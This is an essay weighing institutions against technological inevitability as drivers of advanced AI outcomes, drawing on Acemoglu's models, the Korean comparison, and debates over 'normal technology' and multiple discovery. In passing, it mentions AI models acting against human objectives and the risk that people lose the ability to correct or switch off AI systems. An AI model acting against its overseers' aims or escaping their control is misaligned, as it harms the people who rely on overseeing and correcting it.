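# How much institutions, rather than technology, will determine the outcomes of advanced AI

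## What is being compared: institutions, technology and outcomes

Advanced AI means AI that can do at least most of the intellectual work that people do. Some people think a society's rules and power structures mostly determine how any technology affects it. Others think the technology itself and the competition between states and firms to use it mostly determine the effects, whatever anyone chooses. This disagreement is much older than AI, but it matters for AI because laws, treaties and company rules deserve much more effort if the first view is right.

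Both sides can cite Korea as evidence. The North and the South can draw on the same inventions, and both have mobile phones. Williams (2026), in *Beyond Pyongyang*, estimates that the North has six to seven million mobile lines, on a network that covers about 94 percent of the population. But North Korean phones cannot call abroad, and their data connection reaches only a domestic network, not the internet. A Seoul media organization smuggled one handset out in late 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that it takes a screenshot every five minutes and stores it in a file that only the authorities can open. Income per head in the North is about 3.6 percent of the South's, according to a central bank estimate that The Korea Times (2026) reported.

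Compared with the Korea of 1800, though, the two countries look more alike. *Fertility, Mortality, and Population Growth in 18th and 19th Century Korea* (Cha, 2009) uses family genealogies to estimate that a newborn boy could expect to live 23 years. The figure for the South in 2024 was 80.8 years, according to Statistics Korea's *Complete Life Tables for Korea, 1970-2024* (2025). Worldwide, more than a third of children in 1800 died before the age of five, according to Our World in Data. No country today, including North Korea, has a rate close to that. The improvement is uneven. The average man in the North may own a device that did not exist in 1800, but he seems to be no taller than Korean men were before then. *The biological standard of living in pre-modern Korea*, a study of old militia rosters, tentatively puts the average man of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries at 166 centimeters,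 compared with 165 for modern North Korean men and 172 for South Korean men.

Where and when a Korean lives both matter enormously. Whether institutions account for the difference between places and technology accounts for the difference between dates depends partly on what counts as an institution and what counts as technology.

### Institutions

The economist Douglass North, who did much to start the modern study of institutions as a cause of growth, defined them in *Institutions* (1991) as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". These include formal rules, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal ones, such as taboos, customs, traditions and codes of conduct. North's *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* defines them more briefly as "the rules of the game in a society". Vollrath, in *Why Isn’t the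 Whole World Rich?*, objects that such a broad definition gives little help to anyone looking for changes that a country could make.

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on institutions, defines them in a way he also calls broad. *Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025) includes the economic arrangements that shape incentives and opportunities, from property rights and contract law to market regulation and public education, and the political arrangements that distribute power and constrain its use. The definition also covers how officials interpret and enforce laws, so a constitutional right to property means little if the police seize property anyway. This is broader than a list of written rules, but it covers fewer informal influences than North's definition because Acemoglu treats norms and ideology separately. For the question about AI, a suitable definition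 of institutions is the lasting political and economic rules and arrangements that set people's incentives and determine who holds power and what limits it.

The word "lasting" distinguishes institutions from policies. A policy is a particular decision that someone makes under the existing rules and can reverse under the same rules. The line can blur, as it does with South Korea's cheap credit for the chaebol, conglomerates such as Samsung and Hyundai. Vollrath lists this credit among the institutions that might explain the country's growth, yet a government can in principle end a credit subsidy quickly. In practice, firms that have grown large on cheap credit acquire the means to defend it. If the subsidy determines which firms dominate the economy for a generation, it functions as an institution. The best way to classify an arrangement is probably by how hard it is to undo.

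Culture is harder to separate from institutions. Economists often treat culture, such as a willingness to trust strangers, as a rival explanation to institutions, but this makes little sense if customs already count as institutions. One of North's examples is the Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, who sent goods overseas with agents they could not watch. Because the merchants belonged to a close community, word spread when an agent broke their commercial code, and they could jointly shun him. North's definition makes this arrangement an institution. A narrower definition might count the code as an institution, because it had a penalty and people to impose it, and the fellow feeling behind it as culture. But the code might well have collapsed without that fellow feeling.

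A leader's restraint can be similarly hard to tell apart from an institution. Singapore used to score highly on measures of how far the law constrains the executive, even under Lee Kuan Yew, who in Vollrath's account had no constraints on his power and happened to respect property rights. An investor in Singapore might not have noticed the difference between a constrained ruler and a restrained one. North thought it mattered a lot, because rulers who chose restraint seldom kept to it when wars kept emptying the treasury. The natural test is what happens when the leader dies or changes his mind. Property in Singapore stayed secure after Lee, which suggests either that an institution already existed or that his habits had become one.

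### Technology, known and used

Technology covers methods for getting things done, including machines, designs, recipes and the know-how to use them. The technological frontier is the best methods known anywhere in the world at a given date. The methods a country uses can be far behind it.

North Korean payments are a good illustration. A state bank issued a debit card around 2011 and the central bank issued another in 2015, long after such cards had become ordinary elsewhere, but neither caught on. *More Than Smartphones* (Williams, 2026) passes on the explanation that a disastrous currency revaluation in 2009 had left the public unwilling to trust banks. A 2021 law then created a framework for electronic payments, and by May 2026 visitors to Pyongyang found phone wallets that could book a taxi or order food, and vegetable sellers who accepted them. The basic method was already familiar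 abroad, and the new law seems to have made much of the difference to its use in North Korea, though the spread of smartphones must have helped.

Acemoglu distinguishes between inventing a technology, adopting it and using it efficiently, and argues that bad institutions discourage all three. The distinction matters when reading the evidence because a country's institutions may explain why it lags behind the technological frontier without explaining why the frontier is where it is. Only a few countries have companies that advance the frontier in AI, so for most countries the relevant steps are adoption and use.

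### A fixed path and fixed effects

Technological determinism is the usual name for the view that technology determines outcomes, but it covers several related claims. One is that technology develops along a largely fixed path, with inventions arriving in roughly the same order and form whoever is in charge. Another is that technology has largely fixed effects, so that once a society uses an invention, the consequences are much the same whatever its rules. People often treat these as a single claim, but accepting one doesn't require accepting the other.

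Someone can believe that technology follows a fixed path without believing that its effects are fixed. She might think that smartphones were bound to come once chips, batteries and radio links were good enough, and that no government could have prevented it, but that owning one affects people differently in Seoul than in Pyongyang. She can likewise think that human-level AI will arrive more or less on schedule, and that law and ownership will decide who gains from it.

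The reverse combination is also coherent, and many people hold it. Some campaigners for a ban on AI far more capable than humans believe the path is open, because governments could stop the project if they chose to. They also believe that if anyone builds such AI, people will lose control of it, and that the builder's nationality or good intentions will make little difference. In their view, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether it is built.

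Acemoglu rejects both claims. He ties belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a particular idea of whom digital technology should replace and whom it should favor, and denies that the belief simply follows from scientific progress. He also expects the same AI advances to have different effects under different regulations and incentives. A strict determinist accepts both claims, usually arguing that states and firms that decline a powerful technology lose out to those that adopt it.

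The claim that technology follows a fixed path and the claim that its effects are fixed need different evidence. If several laboratories independently reach the same result within months, that supports a fixed path but is not evidence about the technology's effects. The screenshots on the smuggled phone are evidence against fixed effects, at least for phones, but they are irrelevant to whether anyone could have stopped the smartphone.

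### What could turn out differently with AI

Most research on institutions concerns average income, the outcome economists find easiest to study. AI could also affect how income is distributed, who holds power, and whether people stay safe and in control.

Average income can rise without most people gaining. Suppose AI doubles a country's output and the whole increase goes to the owners of data centers. Average income would double, but most people would gain nothing. A milder version of this may have happened already. Acemoglu cites his work with Pascual Restrepo, which attributes about 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 to the uneven effects of automation on different groups of workers. Acemoglu blames the choices that companies made about how to use digital technology. The percentage alone does not show that, because it is also consistent with the view that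 automation would have had the same effects under any rules. AI could even lower average income. Acemoglu worries about excessive automation, in which firms automate tasks that people would still do more productively.

A country can grow richer without its people gaining power. By Vollrath's figures, South Korea's income per head grew by nearly 9 percent a year during the 1970s, but the country did not democratize until 1988. Advanced AI adds another reason to treat power separately from income. Rulers and employers have always needed large numbers of people to work, administer and fight for them, which has given ordinary people some bargaining strength. AI that could do most of this work might take that strength away, even in a country that was getting richer.

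Safety covers harm from accidents and from misuse. For example, suspected North Korean hackers exploited AI coding tools to attack cryptocurrency organizations, according to *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026). Control means that people can still correct AI systems or switch them off. A country's own good institutions may not be enough to protect it from a loss of control, because a failure in a foreign laboratory could affect it too. There is also much less historical evidence about control. Economists can compare rich countries with poor ones, but nobody has a sample of countries that lost control of advanced AI to compare with those that kept it.

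### How to tell what caused a difference

Villages where farmers hold written titles to their land can earn more than villages without titles even if the titles have no effect. Imagine an island with forty villages, half of them with titles. Villages by the river, where the soil is good, earn 160 coins a year per farmer, and villages in the hills earn 80, with or without titles. If fifteen of the titled villages and five of the untitled ones are by the river, and the rest are in the hills, farmers earn an average of 140 coins in the titled villages and 100 in the untitled ones. The 40-coin difference arises because more of the titled villages are by the river.

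Soil is a confounder here, a factor other than the supposed cause that differs between the groups and could itself explain the difference in outcome. Causation might also run backwards, if river villages have titles because they were already rich enough to pay a surveyor. Vollrath raises this doubt about real countries, suggesting that secure property and honest officials may be luxuries that rich countries can afford rather than what made them rich.

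In another version of the story, the king sends a surveyor to hand out titles in alphabetical order, and the surveyor dies halfway down the list. A village's name has nothing to do with its soil, so each half of the list should contain about ten river villages and ten hill villages. If titles were useless, both halves would earn 120. If the titled half earns 140 instead, the titles are the likely reason. Economists call this a natural experiment, an event that treats similar groups differently for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so that researchers can compare them almost as in a trial.

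The comparison can still mislead. Luck is more likely to even out across forty villages than across two. But if the surveyor also dug a well at every stop, the extra 20 coins are the combined effect of titles and wells, and the comparison cannot separate them. Vollrath makes much the same point about the division of Korea, which he treats as a natural experiment. He considers it strong evidence that institutions matter but poor evidence about which ones. And if a better plow reaches all forty villages in the same year and adds 100 coins to every income, the gap between the two halves of the alphabet stays at 20 coins, even though the plow has raised incomes far more than the titles have.

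### Governance choices and their leverage

An AI governance choice is a deliberate decision by a government, company or international body about how to develop, release, use or own AI. Examples include a law that requires tests before release, a company's decision to hold a model back, and a treaty that limits computing power. The leverage of such a choice is how much it would change an outcome, and for how long, assuming someone is in a position to make it. If the path of AI and its effects are both largely fixed, every choice has low leverage. If only the path is fixed, effort should go into ownership, taxation and rights rather than slowing the technology down. If only the effects are fixed, the important choices are whether and when to build the technology.

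Institutions could decide most of the outcome and still give reformers little leverage. The two Koreas differ in their entire political order, which foreign armies and a war helped to establish, and no parliament debating an AI bill can make a change that large. Acemoglu stresses that powerful groups defend the institutions that favor them, so the arrangements that matter most may be the hardest for reformers to change. But he also thinks that even small institutional differences can have amplified effects in periods of disruption, and he suggests that the arrival of AI may be such a period. If he is right, a modest choice made early could have far more leverage than the same choice in a quieter decade.

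## The case that institutions decide

By Daron Acemoglu's figures, average income in the world's 12 richest countries is about 63 times that in the 11 poorest. He and Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with him, think institutions explain a large part of that gap. They agree that rich countries use better technology, but they think institutions largely determine how well a country invents, adopts and uses it. In their view, technology is therefore one of the main ways in which good institutions make a country rich.

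### Incentives and power

A weaver who could double her output with a better loom has good reason to buy one if she can borrow the money, sell her cloth to anyone and keep most of what she earns. If the governor's cousin has a monopoly on cloth, or tax collectors seize anything that looks new, she will do better to keep her old loom, even if nobody bans the new one.

Acemoglu and Robinson call institutions inclusive when they protect most people and open opportunities to them, and extractive when they take from most people to benefit a few. Protecting a minority is not enough to make institutions inclusive. English planters in colonial Barbados held their estates securely, but Acemoglu still treats the island as a leading example of extractive institutions, because most of its people were enslaved and had no right even to their own labor.

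Extractive institutions can hold back invention even when rulers want more of it. Acemoglu cites his work with David Yang and Jie Zhou on Chinese universities, where deans and party officials influence funding and promotions. Researchers there seem to change their topics to please these superiors, so a government order to innovate may not change what many of them study.

Bad institutions last because they help the people who benefit from them stay in charge. Political institutions give some people formal power, such as a vote or a seat in parliament. Wealth and organization give people informal power, such as the ability to lobby legislators or threaten unrest. Together, these two kinds of power determine the economic rules, which in turn determine who will be wealthy enough to have informal power later. For example, landowners who write the land laws grow richer and can then afford to influence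 the next legislature.

Institutions can also change a great deal and still be shaped by the past. Costa Rica and Guatemala both belonged to the colonial Kingdom of Guatemala, and both remade their institutions after independence. Guatemala's became much more repressive, partly because the country started with different farm sizes and a larger Indigenous population. The trio's best-known statistical evidence for these lasting effects uses the death rates of early European settlers, but the reasoning behind the theory is worth considering apart from that evidence.

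### A curve of possible welfare

Acemoglu's Nobel lecture combines these ideas in one diagram of a society with two groups, the rich and the poor. The horizontal axis shows the welfare of the poor and the vertical axis shows the welfare of the rich, so every way of running the economy is a point on the diagram. The utility-technology possibilities frontier is the outer edge of the points that the society can reach. Despite its name, it differs from the technological frontier, because two countries that know the same methods can have different curves if their laws differ.

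Some changes move a society along its curve, so that one group gains and the other loses. A law that weakens unions might do this, and so might a change in norms. Acemoglu cites evidence that managers pay lower wages if they have absorbed the idea, often at business school, that firms exist for their shareholders. Other changes shift the whole curve. If courts start to enforce contracts fairly, more people invest, and both groups could end up better off. If the ruler's friends acquire monopolies, the curve shifts inward.

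The lecture's equations show why the rich might accept an inward shift. In the model, the rich own the capital, workers choose how hard to work, and the rich can take a share of wages through monopoly, coercion or seizure. The table applies the equations to an economy where capital earns a third of output and the cost of effort rises as in the lecture's illustration. Output is 100 when the rich take nothing.

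| Share of wages the rich take | Output | Income of the rich | Income of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Half | 71 | 47 | 24 |
| Three-quarters | 50 | 42 | 8 |

Taking half of wages shrinks the economy by 29 percent but raises the income of the rich by about 40 percent. This illustrates the central claim of the institutional view, that the people who could change an arrangement can benefit greatly from it even when it is terrible for the country.

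In this example, the rich do best by taking half. Taking three-quarters leaves them worse off too, but a ruling group may still do it because it cannot credibly promise to stop at half. Once a farmer has grown a crop, an unconstrained ruler gains by taking more of it. The farmer expects this and plants less. Economists call this the holdup problem. A parliament that can stop a ruler from seizing crops can therefore make even the ruler richer.

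A choice of technology can move a society along the curve or shift the curve itself. If firms invest in machines that replace workers instead of tools that make workers more productive, owners of capital gain and workers lose. When the government cannot transfer money cheaply between the two groups, choosing the technology may be the only way to favor one of them, and that choice moves society along the curve. When the government can, choosing a less productive technology to favor the owners shifts the curve inward, because a transfer could have given them the same benefit at a lower cost to everyone else. Excessive automation can also shift the curve inward, and even the owners may eventually lose.

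### Why powerful people block useful technology

Powerful people may oppose a useful change because it would cost them money. Acemoglu calls them economic losers. In the second half of the nineteenth century, many Black farmers in what is now South Africa began to prosper by growing food for new markets. British and Dutch colonists did not want to compete with them or lose cheap labor, since prosperous farmers would not work for low wages in the mines. So the colonists adopted a policy of taking land from Black farmers.

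This does not fully explain why countries reject new technology. A group strong enough to keep out a machine could probably let it in and tax the profits instead. Groups without power usually fail to keep machines out, as did the Luddites, skilled English textile workers who opposed new machinery. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) conclude that the people who block technology are mostly those who have power and fear that the technology will make them lose it.

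Their model has a monopolist who also controls the government, and a rival with a better technology. The monopolist blocks the rival if

(q − s)T + Π − sR > C

T is the money the monopolist can take from citizens while in power. q is the monopolist's chance of keeping power if it blocks the technology, and s is its chance if it does not. Π is the profit from the old business, R is the most that a tax on the rival could raise, and C is the cost of blocking. If the new technology is good enough, R is larger than Π, so a monopolist certain to keep power either way (q = s = 1) will welcome the rival and tax it. Blocking a large improvement makes sense only if the improvement threatens the monopolist's hold on power.

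The Nobel lecture has a version that follows an elite over time. Suppose the elite gets 10 a period for as long as it blocks a technology. If it allows the technology, it gets 12 in the first period. After that, it has an even chance of keeping power and getting 12 a period forever or losing power and getting 6 a period forever. How it weighs the two options depends on its discount factor, δ, the value today of 1 unit in the next period. An elite with a discount factor of 0.9 values 10 next period as much as 9 now.

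Blocking is worth 10 / (1 − δ).

Allowing is worth 12 + δ(½ × 12 + ½ × 6) / (1 − δ), which is 12 + 9δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that the elite blocks the technology if 10 is greater than 12 − 3δ, which means δ is greater than 2/3. With a discount factor of 0.9, blocking is worth 100 and allowing is worth 93. With a discount factor of 0.5, blocking is worth 20 and allowing is worth 21, so an impatient elite accepts the technology.

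If the chance of losing power is one-fifth, the elite can expect an average of 10.8 a period after the first. That is more than the 10 it would get by blocking, so it never blocks, however patient it is. In this example, the elite has a reason to block only if the chance is above one-third.

Patience makes an elite more hostile to progress, even though it normally encourages investment, because the gain from the technology starts at once while the harm from losing power lasts forever. It also follows that elites who fear losing power are a greater threat to innovation than secure ones.

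An elite may do better by reserving a technology for its own members than by blocking it or opening it to everyone. If reserving it gives the elite 11 a period and cuts the chance of losing power to one-tenth of what it would be if everyone had access, then with a discount factor of 0.9 this option is worth 105.5, compared with 100 for blocking and 93 for opening up. Acemoglu expects compromises like this, and mentions extra surveillance, red tape and the Egyptian generals who became business owners. A government that fears AI might prefer keeping the best systems in friendly hands to banning them.

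Acemoglu and Robinson use railways as their historical case. In 1850 the United States had 14,518 kilometers of track, Britain 9,797 and Germany 5,856. The Habsburg empire had 1,357 and Russia, by far the largest of these countries, had 501. Landowners in all the European countries stood to lose money from industrialization. In Britain the House of Lords protected landowners' political position, and in Germany landowners formed an alliance with industrialists and later obtained tariffs on imported food. Neither group tried to stop industry. The ruling groups in Russia and Austria-Hungary had a narrower base of support and feared that railways would bring revolution. Friedrich von Gentz, whom Acemoglu describes as a leading Habsburg lawmaker, said the government did not want the masses to become well-off and independent, and asked, "How could we otherwise rule over them?"

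This fits the theory well, but evidence from four European countries cannot establish much. Russia was also poorer than Britain and would probably have had less track under any government. Acemoglu and Robinson call their own explanation of why the countries differed speculative.

Their Russian example also points to a factor missing from both models, the military threat from other countries. Russia's rulers changed their minds after they lost the Crimean War and saw how vulnerable their backwardness made them. In the example above, the elite that blocks gets 10 a period forever, with no risk that a foreign army will reduce that to zero.

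### Critical junctures

Suppose one country lets anyone start a business and its neighbor reserves that right for nobles. While everyone weaves by hand, the difference might be worth a few percent of income. Once someone invents the factory, it might be worth far more, because hundreds of people will try to build factories in the first country and only a few nobles will in the second. Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "critical juncture" for a period when disruption makes existing differences between institutions, even small ones, matter much more than before.

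The disruption can also change the institutions. Countries move to a much higher curve if their elites give way, but fall to a lower one if the elites respond with repression or end up in civil war. The United States faced a similar choice in the late nineteenth century, when a few firms such as Standard Oil and Carnegie Steel dominated their industries and were gaining political influence. Acemoglu thinks it could have ended up like medieval Venice, where a few rich families shut newcomers out of politics and trade. Instead, reformers passed antitrust laws, introduced a federal income tax and made it easier for workers to bargain.

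The theory is hard to test. Any two countries differ in many small ways, so once they have diverged, a historian can nearly always find an earlier difference to explain it. The theory also allows the same shock to improve institutions in one place and ruin them in another, so it predicts little unless it specifies in advance which starting conditions lead to which outcome. Acemoglu lists this as a question that still needs work.

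He nonetheless suggests that AI could be a critical juncture. In his diagram, AI that raises the productivity of ordinary workers shifts the curve outward and spreads the gains, while AI that firms use for excessive automation shifts it inward and tilts it toward owners and the highly educated. The lecture's only evidence that regulations and incentives will determine which happens is the record of earlier automation, so its application to AI is best read as a hypothesis.

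### Choosing the direction of AI

*Power and Progress* (2023), a book by Acemoglu and Johnson, makes the fullest case that societies can choose what their technology does. The book disputes an idea it calls the productivity bandwagon. According to Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress*, a summary of a talk by Acemoglu about the book, economists tend to assume that when technology makes firms more productive, the firms try to hire more people and wages rise. Acemoglu and Johnson think this happens only if the technology makes workers more productive, which a machine that simply replaces them does not, and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

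Acemoglu thinks the AI industry is heading the wrong way. Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese version of an essay he published in July 2026, lists the causes he sees: large technology companies' business models, the difficulty new firms have challenging those companies, an ideological attachment to superhuman machines, and technology leaders' low opinion of human skill. He would prefer tools such as one that warns teachers which pupils are about to struggle. To encourage such tools, he proposes taxing labor and capital at the same rate, subsidizing demonstration projects, taxing digital advertising, and creating markets where experts can sell high-quality data.

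Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against an attack in *The Economist* but calls his proposals too vague. That seems a little harsh, since they include two specific taxes. A better complaint is that nobody knows how much these measures would change what AI companies build. An equal tax rate would remove one reason to replace workers, but a company whose machine does a job at a tenth of the cost would still have a much bigger one.

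In the same essay, Acemoglu forecasts that AI will be able to fully replace less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. He argues that a technical breakthrough is a long way from a useful product. He points out that the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95 percent accurate in 1997, but corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems kept consumers from gaining much from speech recognition for two decades. He also writes that AI's achievements in programming and radiology are confined to laboratory conditions. This is out of date, at least for programming. Developers now use AI for a great deal of ordinary commercial work, and a forecast that assumes they don't is likely to be too low.

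Acemoglu has since put more weight on what AI systems can do and on the harm they might cause. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reproduces questions he posted that autumn, in which he says there is "no doubt" that current models have impressive capabilities. He suggests that the laboratories may be producing "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. In an article that Gans quotes, Acemoglu accepts that current models act against human objectives, but asks whose objectives those are. This question brings AI safety into the institutional view, because if a handful of executives decide what a system should aim for, making the system obey them solves only part of the problem.

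The argument about direction does not depend on the 5 percent forecast. If AI could replace half of all work within ten years, it would matter even more whether companies developed it to replace people or to help them, provided they had the choice.

### Institutions and the pace of adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor focus more on speed. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They explicitly reject technological determinism and the idea that AI will determine its own future.

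"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them and their spread through the economy. For example, a company might invent a model that reads scans better than doctors do. Someone then has to build software that works with a hospital's records, and the hospital has to decide to buy it and settle who is liable for mistakes. Finally, thousands of other hospitals have to reorganize their staff around it. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes few of the limits on the later stages.

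If this is right, institutions affect the outcome even when nobody can stop the inventions. But much of the delay comes from habit, old software and committees that meet once a quarter, rather than from deliberate choice. The delay gives a society time to make good decisions, but it doesn't ensure that anyone makes them.

Narayanan's view has become harder to defend by his own test. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls an interview in which he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Today's AI agents still make odd mistakes, so it is debatable whether they qualify. But they can write programs, search the web and manage files without special preparation for each job, which is much closer to his description than anything available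 when the essay came out.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote, Narayanan (2026) acknowledges that AI is improving very rapidly at software engineering and AI research. He still defends the framework, arguing that it holds unless some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. His main example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Even then, he expects no single laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

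By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had announced a research organization to study AI self-improvement and the obstacles to AI's use. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI could be kept under control without drastic policy interventions. The statements are compatible, because adapting to a technology and controlling it are different problems, but the newer one implies much greater demands on institutions.

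Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who treat every obstacle as worth keeping. They ask how regulators could make clinical trials faster without making them less safe, since trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. This is probably the most practical form of the institutional view, because the slowest stage determines how soon patients benefit, and governments write many of the rules for that stage.

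The framework is much less reassuring about what happens inside an AI company. A firm can use its models to improve its models without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools to adopt them. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, which they take as early evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. But the test required agents to produce good papers by themselves. Agents that write the code and run the experiments while people choose the questions could greatly speed up a laboratory's work, even if they failed this test completely. The result also dates from mid-2026, and newer models have appeared since.

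### How wide the menu is

Acemoglu's framework assumes that developers can choose from a wide range of technologies. In the formal model, they can pick any mix of capital and labor, from almost all labor to almost all capital, at some finite cost. Subsidies and researchers' enthusiasms alter that cost. Modest changes in incentives can change what developers build if they have such a range to choose from, but not if only one technology works well.

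Suppose a school can buy a program that helps its teachers, worth $30,000 a year to the school, or one that replaces some of them, worth $20,000. A $15,000 tax break for replacing staff with software makes the second program the better deal. Without the tax break, the school would buy the first, so the tax law determines the choice. But if the second program improves until it is worth $80,000, the school will buy it with or without the tax break.

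Much therefore depends on how good AI becomes. The blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, because if it can do everything better than people, they will have no jobs left. That goes slightly too far, since people might still pay for a human priest or goalkeeper, but it identifies a weakness in the argument about direction. Each improvement in AI shortens the list of tasks that people do more productively than machines, so less automation counts as excessive. Automation that would have made a country poorer in 2024 could make it richer in 2030, and the objection to it would then be about who receives the money.

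Acemoglu has two replies. First, he argues that human and artificial intelligence differ in kind. People learn from a few examples and from each other, while AI finds patterns in enormous quantities of data, so he thinks it makes sense to combine them. This argument is persuasive only as long as the difference leaves people better at something valuable. Second, he argues in his Nobel lecture that AI is so capable and flexible that its direction matters even more than that of other technologies.

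The flexibility of general-purpose models may weaken his argument here. A model that helps a teacher plan a lesson can also teach it, and the school decides after buying the model whether to use it as a helper or a replacement. Developers could therefore have few designs to choose from, even if buyers have many ways to use them. In that case, subsidies for worker-friendly research would achieve little, but rules about staffing, liability and taxation could still achieve a lot.

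Institutions would still have something important to decide even if only one technology were available. In Acemoglu's model, transferring money is a more efficient way to help a group than distorting the choice of technology, and transfers work just as well when there is only one technology. A country in which AI did all the work could still tax the owners and pay everyone else. But the people who need the money must have enough power to obtain it, and they could not threaten to strike if nobody needed their labor. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that ordinary people gained the vote because they could threaten strikes or revolution, and that elites gave them lasting political rights because temporary concessions were not believable.

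## The case that technology and competition decide

The institutional view assumes that somebody is in a position to choose what a technology becomes. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that hardly anybody is. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the barriers only delay its arrival at the bottom. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

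1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, which limits what people can invent and when.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one soon follows, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies that have never met arrive at similar technologies when they face similar problems.
4. No society can permanently forgo a technology that gives its users a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute.
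5. AI that can do whole jobs without human help is such a technology.
6. So people will build it, whatever anyone decides now.

The three authors founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The most detailed reply, *Technocalvinism*, appeared the same month. Its author, Luke Drago, co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep people economically useful, so he has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. Both sides are recruiting, though these interests don't show which side is right.

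### The order of invention

Nobody could have built a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or lit a street with electricity before anyone could generate it. Barnett and colleagues call these dependencies the tech tree, and say that people discover it rather than design it.

It is hard to dispute that some inventions depend on earlier ones, but these dependencies leave more of the order open than they seem to. Suppose there are six possible inventions in two separate lines of three, and each line has to be developed in order. The dependencies reduce the number of possible orders from 720 to 20, but a society could still finish either line before starting the other. Drago gives the example of computer security, where methods of defense can be developed before better methods of attack.

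Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, made a similar point in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. He said that someone could have designed the seat belt before the car, and drivers would not have had to wait decades for it. But he doubts that people can often choose which technology to develop first. They would have to find two viable lines of work, which is valuable knowledge that investors are already looking for, and then foresee where each leads.

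Dafoe applies the same doubt to his own field. Researchers who worried about AI safety developed the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies also need assistants that do what customers ask, so he suggests that the method might have come perhaps two years later without those researchers. He still thinks safety research is a very good bet, and advises people to look for work that the market would not do in time.

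### Multiple discovery

Barnett and colleagues see AI as another example of inventions arriving once the technology they depend on exists. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Several earlier inventions came from more than one person at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminum by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently built jet engines in the late 1930s. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both submitted nearly identical telephone designs to the patent office.

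The sociologist Robert Merton took this idea furthest. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he treated independent repetition as the normal case and discoveries made only once as exceptions that needed explaining. He even proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that if the discoverer had died young, someone else would have done the work. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about Merton, describes his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries were unknown after his death and were made again by other scientists. This is better evidence than the telephone, because nobody could have copied Cavendish, but it concerns only one man.

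*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) took a list of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for rivals to each, since a list of famous coincidences cannot show how common they are. Of these inventions, 105 had some kind of parallel effort, counting workable descriptions and serious failed attempts. In 72 cases, at least two people succeeded or came close. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. The rate varied little over the period or between fields such as chemistry and electronics.

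Some of these are judgment calls. Thomas Hancock seems to have begun work on vulcanized rubber only after he got a sample of Charles Goodyear's, so his success is poor evidence that someone else was about to vulcanize rubber anyway. But the count probably misses many people who would have succeeded later, because once an invention such as the light bulb is on sale, others have little reason to invent it again.

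Independent discovery is much less common in ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy assumes the average project was half finished, which makes the risk of being beaten over a whole project about 2.5 percent. A study of structural biologists, who register their results before publication, found that 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. At the US patent office, formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02 percent of successful applications.

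These numbers leave a lot of room for chance. If the probability that someone else will publish an idea is p in any year, the probability that nobody does so for 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰. That is 67 percent if p is 2 percent and 54 percent if p is 3 percent, but only 12 percent if p is 10 percent. Clancy presents evidence that important problems attract many more researchers, and concludes that the core of human knowledge would have been discovered anyway, while the more minor discoveries could easily have been different.

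Scientific communities also drift apart when they cannot talk to each other. During the First World War, the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

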